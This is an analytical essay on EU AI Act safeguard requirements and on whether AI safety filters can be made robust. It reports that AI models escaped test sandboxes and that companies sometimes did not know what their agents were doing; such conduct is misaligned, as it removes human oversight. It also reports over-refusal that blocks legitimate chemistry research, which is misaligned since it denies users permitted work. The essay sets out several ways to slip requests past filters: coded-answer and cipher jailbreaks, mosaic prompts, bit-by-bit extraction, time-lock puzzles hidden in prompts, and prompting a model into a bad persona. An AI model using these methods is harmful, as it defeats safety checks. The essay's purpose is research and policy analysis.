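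Measure 7.2 requires the provider to explain in detail why the risk is acceptable and what safety margin it used. The provider must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold. For the biology classifier, these might include the spread of a universal jailbreak or theft of the weights.

Measure 7.3 requires a description of every safety mitigation, how it meets Measure 5.1 and what its limitations are. The Code's example of a limitation is that training a model on examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour harder to spot later. A developer might then wrongly conclude that the behaviour was gone.

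The provider must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have drawn out the model's abilities as fully as they can. This comparison is probably the most useful part of the report for judging robustness, because it shows how much the case for release depends on the safeguards. If the classifier is all that prevents the model from giving serious help with a weapon, the AI Office should want much stronger evidence that it works than if the model would be fairly harmless without it.

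Providers have to update the report if events seriously undermine the justification. For their most capable models, they must update it at least every six months, with some exceptions. The public gets a summary where one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and the provider can leave out details that would weaken its safeguards. Omitting them is reasonable, since a precise account of a classifier's gaps would help people exploit them, but it leaves outside researchers unable to check much of the argument.

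### What the Code leaves open

The Code requires a provider to justify its safeguards in writing but sets no number for how strong they must be. Measure 5.1 does not state how many hours of attack a classifier should withstand or how often it may fail. "Sufficiently" has to mean enough to make the risk acceptable, and the provider proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two companies could choose quite different levels and both claim to follow the Code.

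There are good reasons for leaving out a number. Safeguards against biological weapons need a different level of robustness from safeguards against misleading advertisements, and a figure chosen in 2025 might have become outdated, as critics say the Act's computation threshold has. A provider could also tune its safeguards to pass one fixed test.

The lack of a specified attacker is harder to defend, because the Code describes one elsewhere in enough detail for a security team to plan against. Under Commitment 6, which covers model theft and other unauthorised access, the outside attackers that providers must consider include groups roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. Such a group has major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company.

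Measure 5.1 has no equivalent for jailbreaks or fine-tuning. The Code's rules on evaluations require testers to match the abilities of the people who might misuse the model, but the provider writes the scenarios that determine who those people are. A provider that imagines a lone amateur will accept a weaker classifier than one that imagines a well-funded group. If the AI Office could add only one thing to Measure 5.1, a description of the attacker would be more useful than a number, which would mean little without it.

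The Code relies heavily on the "state of the art", which it defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond what providers already accept as best practice. Providers will often have to match it, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. The standard therefore rises as safeguards improve. But the state of the art is relative to what others can do, so it may be inadequate, for example if a determined attacker can defeat even the best known classifier within a week.

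Under the duty not to proceed, a provider cannot excuse an unacceptable risk by pointing out that nobody has a better safeguard. But the provider, which wants to release the model, also makes the first judgement about whether the risk is acceptable. The duty therefore solves this problem only if the AI Office is willing and able to disagree with that judgement.

### Who has signed the Code

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, listed 21 signatories of the Code in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and DeepSeek, two of the best-known publishers of open-weight models, were not on the list.

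A company that does not sign the Code must still obey the Act and, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, demonstrate compliance by other means. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the Code's own objectives. In practice, the AI Office can hold a signatory to a known procedure, whereas a company outside the Code can propose its own idea of a robust safeguard.

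### Enforcement up to December 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could investigate providers, order corrective measures and impose fines only from 2 August 2026, according to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission, acting through the AI Office, can also demand access to a model to evaluate it. It adopted the detailed procedure for these evaluations on 20 July, according to Sorainen's *European Legal Update* (2026).

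The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Mondaq's date of 29 August must be too late, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported on 26 August that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission had used its new powers that week.

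The Commission sent one set of requests, on copyright and training data, to more than 30 companies. It sent the other, on safety and security, to some developers of the most advanced models, but did not name those developers. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the safety questions concerned protection against theft by people or by AI, access for outside evaluators, how developers use outside safety recommendations, and monitoring after release. She did not mention resistance to jailbreaks, although the questions themselves may cover it.

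If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one. The Commission can then evaluate the model itself or order specific measures. In September, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission was building its own secure environments for testing advanced models, so that it would not have to rely only on providers' statements.

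The AI Office has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in late July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), though the Office as a whole is larger. The Office also has a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, and can draw on the Scientific Panel's 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) noted criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. The Scientific Panel first met in person on 23 November, according to the European Commission.

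The attack on Hugging Face has raised the question of whether the Act covers incidents during internal tests. The answer could limit what the AI Office does about weak safeguards. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* explains that the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so some experts doubt that it covers such incidents. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official accepts that the rules do not apply during testing, but maintains that they do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

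Even under the official's reading, the AI Office could enforce the Act against a provider whose sandbox had failed, but might have no power over an equally weak sandbox that had not failed yet. That reading is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's own guidelines, under which a model's life, and the provider's duties, begin at the main pre-training run. Signatories of the Code have at least promised to keep the risk acceptable throughout development.

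On 6 November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their models' escapes from test environments, asking how many there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had occurred in Europe. Virkkunen confirmed in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that both companies had filed incident reports, as the Act requires. But she admitted that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. The AI Office was still analysing the replies to its August requests. Hardwareluxx had reported in October that the Commission had found no breach and imposed no penalty, and in November Virkkunen still described formal investigations only as a possibility.

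## The view that layered safeguards can be made good enough

Most companies that build general-purpose models treat safeguards as an engineering problem. They accept that some attacks will succeed and try to make successful attacks rare, slow and difficult. Computer security works the same way. A bank's website runs on software that almost certainly contains flaws, so the bank fixes the flaws it knows about, watches for intruders and limits what any one intruder can reach.

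Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind doubt that developers can train a model to resist every jailbreak. They combine refusal training with monitoring, restricted access and protection of the weights, so that misuse becomes "difficult or unappealing". They acknowledge that other approaches might offer stronger theoretical guarantees, but these may not be ready in time. Since they think very powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, they prefer measures that developers can add to the models they already build.

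Anthropic acknowledges that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences, and in its February 2025 announcement it set the goal of reducing risks to "acceptable levels". OpenAI also uses layers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* quotes OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5, which describes a fast classifier that checks whether a conversation is about biology and a second classifier, which needs more compute, that examines only the conversations that are.

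The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares layered safeguards to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which together reduce infections a lot although each often fails. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that layering safeguards is better than looking for one extremely dependable technique, because no known technique is dependable enough by itself.

### How written rules become a classifier

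Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented example of this approach. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first version, which starts with a "constitution" made up of two lists of topics in plain English, one harmful and one harmless. For chemical weapons, the harmful list includes obtaining restricted chemicals and scaling up their production. The harmless list includes common medicines, household chemicals and school chemistry. Adding examples from the harmful list improved robustness by more than 40%, probably because the classifiers learned the boundary between harmful and harmless topics more precisely.

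A language model that hasn't been trained to refuse then writes questions and answers on every topic in both lists. Another model removes any refusals. Attackers rarely ask plainly, so the developers also translate the examples, paraphrase them and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. If a new danger appears, they can edit the lists and generate new examples without collecting real ones.

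They use these examples to fine-tune two classifiers. The input classifier reads the whole prompt and also blocks any attempt to agree on a code or cipher with the model, whatever the subject, because a coded answer might get past the second classifier.

After each token the main model generates, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. The classifier has to predict harm before it appears because the user has already seen everything generated before the stop. In a check on 10,000 attacks, it stopped 117 answers only after harmful content had appeared.

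### The tests of the first version

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and 183 actively took part. They tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for a reward of up to $15,000. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the testers spent 4,720 hours trying, with a plausible range of about 3,200 to 7,400. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions, although nine answered more than six.

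To measure what each safeguard contributed, the researchers replayed a sample of the testers' prompts. The attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safeguards. The rate was probably this low because many testers had changed the meaning of the questions to get them past the classifiers. Refusal training reduced the success rate to 14%, the input classifier to 2%, and both classifiers together to 0.5%.

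The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would have made it useless as a product. The researchers then built a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons and tested it with 10,000 artificial jailbreaks. The classifiers reduced the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

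In February 2025 Anthropic opened a demonstration to the public. According to its updated announcement, 339 participants got past at least the first of eight questions, and attacks totalled about 3,700 hours. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

People who hold the engineering view consider this result tolerable because Anthropic deliberately kept the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal use, it could investigate accounts that repeatedly triggered the classifiers, and retrain the classifiers once it found a successful attack. The participants also had a program that told them immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out in a laboratory. But a provider can only fix the classifiers if it notices the attack, and someone who plans to use a jailbreak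 has no reason to report it.

### Why partial protection might be enough

Making a weapon takes many steps, so a safeguard that only sometimes works might still ruin the project. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a 50-step process. They assume that a person with full help from an unguarded model has a 95% chance of getting each step right, and therefore about an 8% chance of completing all 50. With the classifiers in place, they assume the person gets full help on 60% of the steps and partial help on the rest, where the chance of success is only 50%. The average chance per step falls to 77%, and the chance of completing all 50 falls to about two in a million.

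That result depends heavily on the assumption that a single mistake ends the project. If people can try each failed step once more, with the same odds, the chance of success becomes about 88% without the classifiers and 7% with them. A thirteenfold reduction is still valuable, but much smaller than in the original calculation. Sharma and colleagues call the model illustrative and note that people can recover from some errors.

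Jailbreaks can also make the model less useful to the attacker. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74% of a set of very difficult science questions under normal conditions, but only 32% under one attack that split up the question and disguised the answer. It answered 49% correctly under another attack of this kind, so attackers can probably find methods that reduce its accuracy less.

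### Is the developer a fair judge?

Anthropic built the classifiers, chose the questions, defined success and used its own models to grade the answers. It also wanted to sell the product. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, criticised Anthropic for making a single universal jailbreak the goal. He thought an attack that worked on some of the questions would already show a worrying gap.

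Sharma and colleagues defend their target by assuming the attacker is a non-expert who needs reliable help with nearly every step and can't tell a wrong answer from a right one. The target is reasonable for that attacker. But a trained chemist stuck on two steps could do a lot with a jailbreak that answers only two questions, so the bounty results give much less reassurance about experts like this.

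The grading was also imperfect. Many of the best-scoring reports had exploited the marking scheme, for instance with very long answers that happened to mention enough of the expected terms, which would make the classifiers look worse than they were. In the public demonstration, the grading model sometimes refused to mark an answer because of its content, which could hide a successful jailbreak. Anthropic estimates that regrading would have changed 0.26% of the results.

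Shah and colleagues recommend that people who did not build a safeguard should attack it, since its builders could overlook the same flaws when testing it. They also recommend giving the attackers advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences, to make up for a real adversary's greater persistence. Anthropic brought in outsiders, described the design to them, and published results unfavourable to its product. These are good reasons to take the figures seriously, but a developer's own tests are still weaker evidence than tests by people with nothing to gain from the outcome.

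### Blocked research

A refusal rate of 0.38% can affect some users much more than others. A chemist may encounter the classifiers every day, while someone asking for a recipe almost never will. Sharma and colleagues found that the practical version wrongly blocked 1.5% of questions from a standard chemistry test, but 26% of the chemistry questions in a much harder set. In real conversations about chemistry, it blocked 3.4% in addition to the 3.6% that the model had already refused.

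These figures support the objection that safeguards obstruct legitimate science. They are most likely to block some of the people who would gain most from a capable model, including researchers working on antidotes and vaccines. Frequent refusals may also drive these people to an open-weight model with no classifiers, which would hurt both security and the provider.

Defenders of the engineering view think they can reduce this fault. Larger classifiers made fewer mistakes on difficult chemistry at the same level of robustness, which suggests that much of the problem was poor understanding of the subject. Providers could also loosen the filters for vetted laboratories, though that would help established institutions more than students or small companies without the right paperwork.

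### The second version

After the first version, Anthropic's testers found the two attacks mentioned earlier, in which the attacker scatters a request through harmless text or has the model disguise its answer. Both worked because one classifier read only the prompt and the other only the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a replacement, the exchange classifier, that reads the answer together with the prompt. If a prompt establishes that "food flavouring" means a dangerous chemical, this classifier can recognise the recipe that follows. With it, testers found serious vulnerabilities less than half as often per attempt, but the classifiers cost 50% more to run.

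To reduce the computation needed, the researchers put a probe in front of the exchange classifier. The probe adds almost no computation because it reuses what the main model has already computed. It scores every conversation and sends about 5.5% to the classifier. For those, the system combines the two scores, with slightly more weight on the probe's, and stops the answer if the combined score is too high.

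Anthropic ran this system on a month of real traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting in December 2025. It flagged 0.05% of requests, and Anthropic estimates that it adds about 1% to the computation required. In an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious vulnerability, defined as an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions in enough detail. They found no universal jailbreak.

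The cost savings are very large and hard to dispute. The improvement in robustness is less certain because it rests on a single vulnerability. At the first version's rate, 198,000 attempts should have produced about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities. If vulnerabilities turn up at random, there is roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none even if the new system is no better. The comparison with an intermediate version, which used two classifiers and no probe, is weaker still, because at that version's rate the expected number is only 1.7. Expert attackers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for that intermediate version, with considerable effort and automated tools.

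Anthropic's claim of an 87% drop in refusals compares a rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025. But when the researchers rebuilt the first version with newer settings, it refused only 0.073% of traffic. Two of the intermediate designs also refused less than the final one.

### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose a provider has three safeguards, and each misses 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, the share of attacks that gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general rule of multiplying the miss rates. But if the same attacks get past every safeguard, the second and third add nothing, and 10% still succeed. Testing each safeguard on its own would give the same results in both cases, even though the second system lets through a hundred times as many attacks.

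Most real systems fall somewhere between these extremes. For two safeguards that examine the same input, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the share of attacks that passes both as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the failures. With two miss rates of 10%, this comes to 1% plus ρ times 9%. A correlation of only 0.1 nearly doubles the leak, to 1.9%, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 5.5%. The second safeguard still helps as long as it stops anything the first one misses.

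Failures in different layers are likely to be correlated for several reasons. Attackers will keep using a disguise that works rather than choose their methods at random. Both of Anthropic's original classifiers learned from the same lists of topics, so both could miss a topic that the lists left out. A software fault can also undermine a good classifier. During the first bounty programme, one apparent universal jailbreak turned out to exploit an error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged the output.

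*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) notes that nuclear safety requires layers to be independent so that one cause cannot defeat several at once. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts a software experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separate programmers wrote programs to the same specification, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In a later study of code written by twelve AI models, combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their failures were independent. Buying classifiers from different companies therefore does not guarantee that they will fail independently, and *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) notes that earlier work has measured correlated errors between different companies' models.

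Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on two small, older open-weight models, using 100 harmful requests. They first ran the same attack twice with no safeguard, and the two runs succeeded on largely the same requests, with a correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards had a correlation clearly different from that. Some requests are easier to get answered whatever the safeguard, and this explains much of the overlap. The experiment gives no support for multiplying the safeguards' miss rates, though it doesn't prove that they share a weakness. Where the comparison was precise enough to tell, more attacks succeeded against all seven safeguards together than the separate results had predicted.

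Adding layers can also block more harmless requests. If each of three safeguards wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests, together they block 1% when they make the same mistakes and about 3% when they make different ones. Independent safeguards therefore stop more attacks but also block more legitimate users. Alotaibi and Ahmed's combined system refused 83% of harmless test requests, more than the predicted 60%. Commercial safeguards refuse far fewer harmless requests, but the same trade-off applies to them.

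Anthropic's second version avoids some false alarms because a suspicious probe score leads to a closer look instead of a refusal. However, an attack that the probe misses never reaches the exchange classifier. If each stage independently missed 10% of attacks, and the system blocked only those that both stages caught, it would miss 19%. Anthropic compensates by making the probe very sensitive, so it sends the classifier about a hundred times as many conversations as the system finally refuses.

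Developers can make safeguards less likely to fail on the same attacks by choosing ones that work differently. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks, the scores of Anthropic's probe and its external classifier were less correlated than those of two external classifiers. The probe and classifier together also stopped more attacks than either alone. However, the people who wrote those attacks were not trying to fool the probe. One of the probes that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested distinguished harmful from harmless prompts well under ordinary conditions, but stopped none of the attacks designed to fool it.

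The case for layers is strongest when they rely on different kinds of evidence. A clever phrase might get past both a probe and a classifier, since both depend on the same conversation. But it would not help an attacker pass an identity check or hide months of suspicious activity from someone reviewing the account.

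## The view that no safeguard can be fully robust

Some researchers think that no amount of engineering will make safeguards fully robust. Attackers have often beaten new defences, but that record can't prove that they will beat the next one. The case also includes more ambitious mathematical arguments that certain safeguards must fail, however well they are built. Each argument relies on assumptions about the model, the safeguard or the attacker, which determine how far the result applies to a real product.

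### When a perfect guard can exist

In their November preprint *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) ask when a filter on a model's outputs could be perfect. They define a policy as the set of outputs that someone wants to forbid, and a guard as a program that reads a prompt and the model's output, then blocks or passes the output. A guard is exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one.

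A policy is decidable if some algorithm can correctly determine, for any text and in finite time, whether the policy forbids it. A ban on a list of phrases is decidable, because a program can search the text for them. The theorem is that if a model can produce any finite string of characters, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

In the easy half of the proof, the policy is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can determine whether any given output is forbidden. The guard can run that algorithm on each output and block the forbidden ones.

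For the other half, suppose someone has an exact guard and wants to know whether the policy forbids a particular text. The guard needs a prompt as well as an output, so they try every combination of prompt and random seed, in a fixed order, until the model produces the text. This search must end because the model can produce any text. They then run the guard on that prompt and text, and the verdict is correct because the guard is exact. This procedure works for every text, so it is an algorithm that decides the policy. If no such algorithm can exist, an exact guard cannot exist either.

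A guard for an undecidable policy must also misjudge infinitely many outputs. If it misjudged only finitely many, a programmer could make it exact by adding a list of those outputs with the correct verdicts, but no guard for an undecidable policy can be exact. A guard that lets nothing forbidden through must therefore block infinitely many permitted outputs.

Several policies that people might want are undecidable in their general form. Amer and colleagues give three examples: forbidding every false statement of arithmetic and no true one, forbidding programs according to what they do when run, and forbidding messages that would lead a perfectly obedient reader to do harm. This reader also has unlimited time and memory, so the last result does not apply to ordinary people.

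The theorem concerns only the strictest of the three senses of "robust", in which a safeguard never fails. It shows that when a policy is undecidable, no safeguard can meet this standard and also let through everything a user may legitimately have. A safeguard can still meet the standard by blocking everything.

The assumption that a model can produce any string is also false of real models, which stop at some maximum length. The number of possible outputs is therefore finite, so a table with the right verdict for each one would be an exact guard. Nobody could build this table, since a model that chooses among 100,000 tokens can write 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different answers of 1,000 tokens. Amer and colleagues also prove that, for an undecidable policy, no single algorithm can produce the right guard for every length limit. But a particular system might have an exact guard much more compact than a table,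 and the theorem gives no reason to think that this guard would require much computation.

### Predicting a deletion and stopping one

Suppose an AI agent writes a program, and a policy forbids any program that would delete a company's customer file. A safeguard has to determine from the program's text whether it would delete the file, before anyone runs it.

Many programs are easy to judge, but someone could write one that deletes the file only if a long calculation finishes. The calculation might be a search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, is that no such number exists, so the guard would have to determine whether the conjecture is true. Running the program for an hour as a test would not help, because the deletion might come in the second hour. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program,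 whether it will ever finish. An exact guard against deletion would give us such an algorithm, so it cannot exist.

Monitoring a program as it runs is much easier. Before each action, the monitor either lets the program continue or stops it. To protect the file, it only has to recognise the command that deletes the file. If the program reaches that command, the monitor stops it. If the calculation goes on forever, the program never reaches the command, so the monitor doesn't intervene. The monitor therefore prevents every deletion and never interrupts a harmless program.

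Amer and colleagues prove a matching theorem for monitors. An exact monitor exists if and only if an algorithm can decide, for any finite sequence of actions, whether the sequence breaks the policy. For example, an algorithm can easily check whether a given sequence includes deleting the customer file, even though whether a program will ever delete the file is undecidable.

The monitor works only if someone has specified the harmful actions in advance and it can detect and stop every action. A program that overwrites the customer file with zeros does the same damage as deleting it, without using the delete command. A model that escapes from its sandbox, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026, may act where there is no monitor.

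Monitoring actions also doesn't help much when the harm lies in what a text contains. If an agent writes instructions for making a pathogen and emails them to someone, its actions are ordinary ones, such as writing a file and sending a message. The monitor would have to judge the instructions before they left the system, and if the policy on texts is undecidable, no monitor can do that exactly. The theorem on monitors therefore helps with controlling agents, but not with filtering what a chatbot writes.

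Another way to avoid the problem is to restrict the programs. If each program must stop within a number of steps that the guard can calculate from the program's text, the guard can run a copy for that many steps and check what the copy does.

### Coded answers and harmless fragments

A length limit helps less if the user can decode messages. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) starts from the reasonable principle that if a provider forbids a text, it should also forbid an encrypted copy sent to someone who has the key. The paper assumes that the model can apply any code the user describes, and that the provider doesn't know which codes the user can reverse.

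For any harmless poem, there is some code that turns a forbidden bomb recipe into exactly that poem. The user might know the code, so a filter that checks only the poem has to forbid it to be sure of blocking the recipe. The same reasoning applies to every other harmless answer, so the provider must forbid everything or permit everything, even if all answers are short.

The theorem's weakness is that it allows any code, including one that turns a particular recipe into a particular poem, which only someone who already had the recipe could design. Glukhov and colleagues accept that a real attacker usually doesn't know the answer in advance and needs a general method, such as encryption. Simple encryption produces gibberish, which a provider can block. They also acknowledge that the theorem does not cover a filter that reads the prompt along with the answer, as Anthropic's exchange classifier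 does, because the text it reads may include the user and the model agreeing on a code. The attacker then has to disguise the request for a code as well.

Their other attack, which they call a mosaic prompt, is harder to defend against. In three separate conversations, a user asks for an email inviting someone to download an attachment, a function that records keystrokes in a file, and a function that emails a file to a server. Each has legitimate uses, but together they can be used to steal passwords. A filter that examines one conversation at a time cannot detect the combination.

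Even if a provider allowed only "yes" and "no" as answers, a user could extract a forbidden text one bit at a time. A page of 3,000 characters, at eight bits each, would take 24,000 questions, which account monitoring should detect. Ordinary mosaic attacks need far fewer questions, but the user has to know which pieces to ask for and how to assemble them, so these attacks help experts more than beginners.

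The theorem on codes is about whether a filter can be unbreakable. The mosaic attack also bears on whether a filter is hard to break, because people can use it against real products. However, Glukhov and colleagues don't measure how much effort the attack takes. They conclude that developers should treat filtering as a computer security problem and rely on access controls and user monitoring. Defenders of layered safeguards recommend something quite similar.

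### Behaviour that training makes rare

Refusal training makes bad behaviour unlikely but may leave a small chance of it. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that a small chance is enough for an attacker. They describe a model as a mixture of two imaginary speakers, one badly behaved and one well behaved:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

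Here P is the probability the model assigns to a text, P₋ and P₊ are the probabilities the bad and good speakers would assign to it, and α is the bad speaker's share of the mixture. Safety training makes α very small.

A prompt can make that share grow. If the prompt consists of sentences that the bad speaker would be much more likely to write, the model continues as though the bad speaker were talking. Each sentence multiplies the odds in the bad speaker's favour, by a factor that depends on how different the speakers are. Wolf and colleagues call this difference β and prove that a misleading prompt needs no more than about

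(1/β)(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences. They score behaviour from −1 to +1, and ε is how far the model's average score may remain above the highest average the bad speaker ever gets.

This is worrying because the number of sentences an attacker needs grows only logarithmically as the bad speaker's share shrinks. Suppose β is 5, at the low end of the estimated range, and ε is 0.1. If the bad speaker's share is one in a billion, about five sentences are enough. If further training makes the share another billion times smaller, the attacker still needs only about nine.

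To test the theory, the researchers used the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. Nobody can extract the imaginary bad speaker from a model, so they fine-tuned a copy to be disagreeable as a stand-in and prompted the original model with its sentences. The original became disagreeable after about three sentences, roughly as predicted. Adding instructions to behave well delayed this by about one sentence.

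In the experiment, the difference between the speakers was about five times larger in the safety-trained model than in the base model. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that safety training might therefore make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to bring out with the right prompt.

The theorem assumes that the mixture describes the model fairly and that the bad speaker stays bad whatever the prompt. It covers only the model itself, not a system with a classifier that might recognise a prompt full of bad sentences. Disagreeableness is only a style of speaking, whereas a working recipe for a pathogen requires knowledge. If developers have filtered that knowledge out of the training data, the relevant α may be zero, and then the theorem doesn't guarantee that any prompt will elicit the recipe.

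Unlike the theorems on perfect filters, this one is mainly about whether a safeguard is hard to break, and it measures the attacker's effort by prompt length. Within its assumptions, it is a good argument against relying on refusal training alone.

### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Providers want filters that use much less compute than the model itself. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows how an attacker could exploit that difference with a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve, even with many computers working in parallel.

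In a common version, the solver starts with a number r and squares it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by n, the product of two secret primes. With n = 77, r = 2 and t = 10, ten squarings give 16. The person who made the puzzle knows that 77 is 7 × 11, so they can take a shortcut. They calculate (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, find that 2¹⁰ leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, and get the same answer from 2⁴ = 16. With very large primes and a t in the billions, the shortcut still takes only a moment, but the solver has to do every squaring.

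The attack uses the puzzle in four steps:

1. The attacker makes a puzzle and encrypts a harmful request, using the puzzle's answer as the key.
2. The attacker hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in an innocent-looking prompt. A text generator normally makes random choices as it picks each word, and the attacker substitutes the hidden data for those random choices.
3. The filter passes the prompt. Without time to solve the puzzle, it cannot distinguish this prompt from an ordinary one.
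4. The model, which has more computing power, extracts the puzzle, solves it, decrypts the request and carries it out.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles are secure and that the filter runs much faster than the model. It also needs a model that carries out the last step, so Ball and colleagues construct one, though they admit that its behaviour may be contrived. An ordinary chatbot isn't built to search prompts for hidden puzzles. If the attacker and the model share a secret key, a similar result holds even against much more powerful filters, which might matter if someone had tampered with the model's training.

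A filter on the model's answer could still catch the attack if the answer were obviously harmful, so Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem for outputs whose harm is hard to recognise. In their construction, the harm depends on a puzzle hidden in the output that neither the model nor the filter has time to solve, so even a filter with more computing power than the model fails. The theorem captures in abstract form a real worry that a complex business plan or scientific design might have consequences nobody can foresee by reading it. The theorem has little bearing on bomb recipes, which are fairly easy to recognise.

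Ball and colleagues conclude that safety cannot come from filters outside the model, and that an AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgement, but their theorems don't support such broad conclusions. They prove that no filter-building method works for every possible model, but a provider only needs a method that works for its own model. The prompt-filter theorem also assumes that the filter, when in use, has no access to the model's internal computations, so it doesn't cover probes, which read those computations.

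They can fairly reply that contrived weaknesses sometimes become real ones. In 2016, attackers stole over $60 million by exploiting a flaw in contracts on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform. The flaw had once seemed to be of only theoretical interest. This is a reason to look for such weaknesses in real models, but it is not evidence that they exist there.

The prompt-filter theorem shows that no filter for the specially built model can both accept ordinary prompts and be unbreakable. Breaking a filter may also take little effort, since an attacker can write the disguised prompt about as quickly as an ordinary one.

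### Two broader claims of impossibility

Vassilev (2025), of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, claims in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that any set of guardrails will let some adversarial prompts through. The argument adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent system of rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved.

The unprovable statement in Vassilev's argument is that every program that outputs a certain prompt is longer than n bits. That statement is about how far the prompt can be compressed, and a guard doesn't need to know this to judge whether the prompt is dangerous. Vassilev also takes the prompt from a set defined as the prompts the policy already blocks.

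A simple example shows that the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose the policy is to block every prompt containing the word "bomb". A short program can enforce it perfectly. But infinitely many prompts contain the word, so Vassilev's proof would also apply to this policy and would imply that the program misses one of them, which is a contradiction. The version of the proof for prompts of limited length has another fault. In one of its two cases, the statement it describes as a truth the checker fails to prove is false.

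Vassilev has a better argument that doesn't depend on the theorem. Because language is ambiguous, fixed rules will misjudge some requests. For example, a request to explain how people break banks' encryption could come from a historian, a student or a thief. Vassilev's advice to keep searching for new adversarial prompts and updating the rules is also sensible.

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, goes further and claims that safe, highly capable AI is a logical contradiction. Yao argues that developers use machine learning because they can't write down every rule, but that they would need every rule to produce the examples that teach a model to be safe. However, machine learning is useful because models can generalise from incomplete examples. They may generalise badly, and developers should measure that risk, but it doesn't make safe, highly capable AI a contradiction.

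Yao offers five supposedly independent proofs. The geometric one is meant to show that safe networks have zero volume in the space of all possible networks, so training will almost never find one. Yao argues that a small change to a safe network's weights can make it unsafe, but also assumes that the margin of safety changes continuously with the weights. Under that assumption, if a network has more margin than it needs, every sufficiently small change leaves it safe, so the safe networks around it fill a region with nonzero volume. Yao's own experiment also fits poorly with the claim. Of 50,000 randomly chosen simple policies, 186 (0.372%) met the safety threshold. If safe policies had zero volume, random sampling should find none.

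A related argument is that safe policies are extremely rare among all possible policies. If exactly one policy is assumed to be safe, then with ten yes-or-no inputs the safe share is about one in 10³⁰⁸. But most questions have many safe answers, and training doesn't pick policies at random. Developers routinely produce networks that write grammatical English, although these are also extremely rare among random networks.

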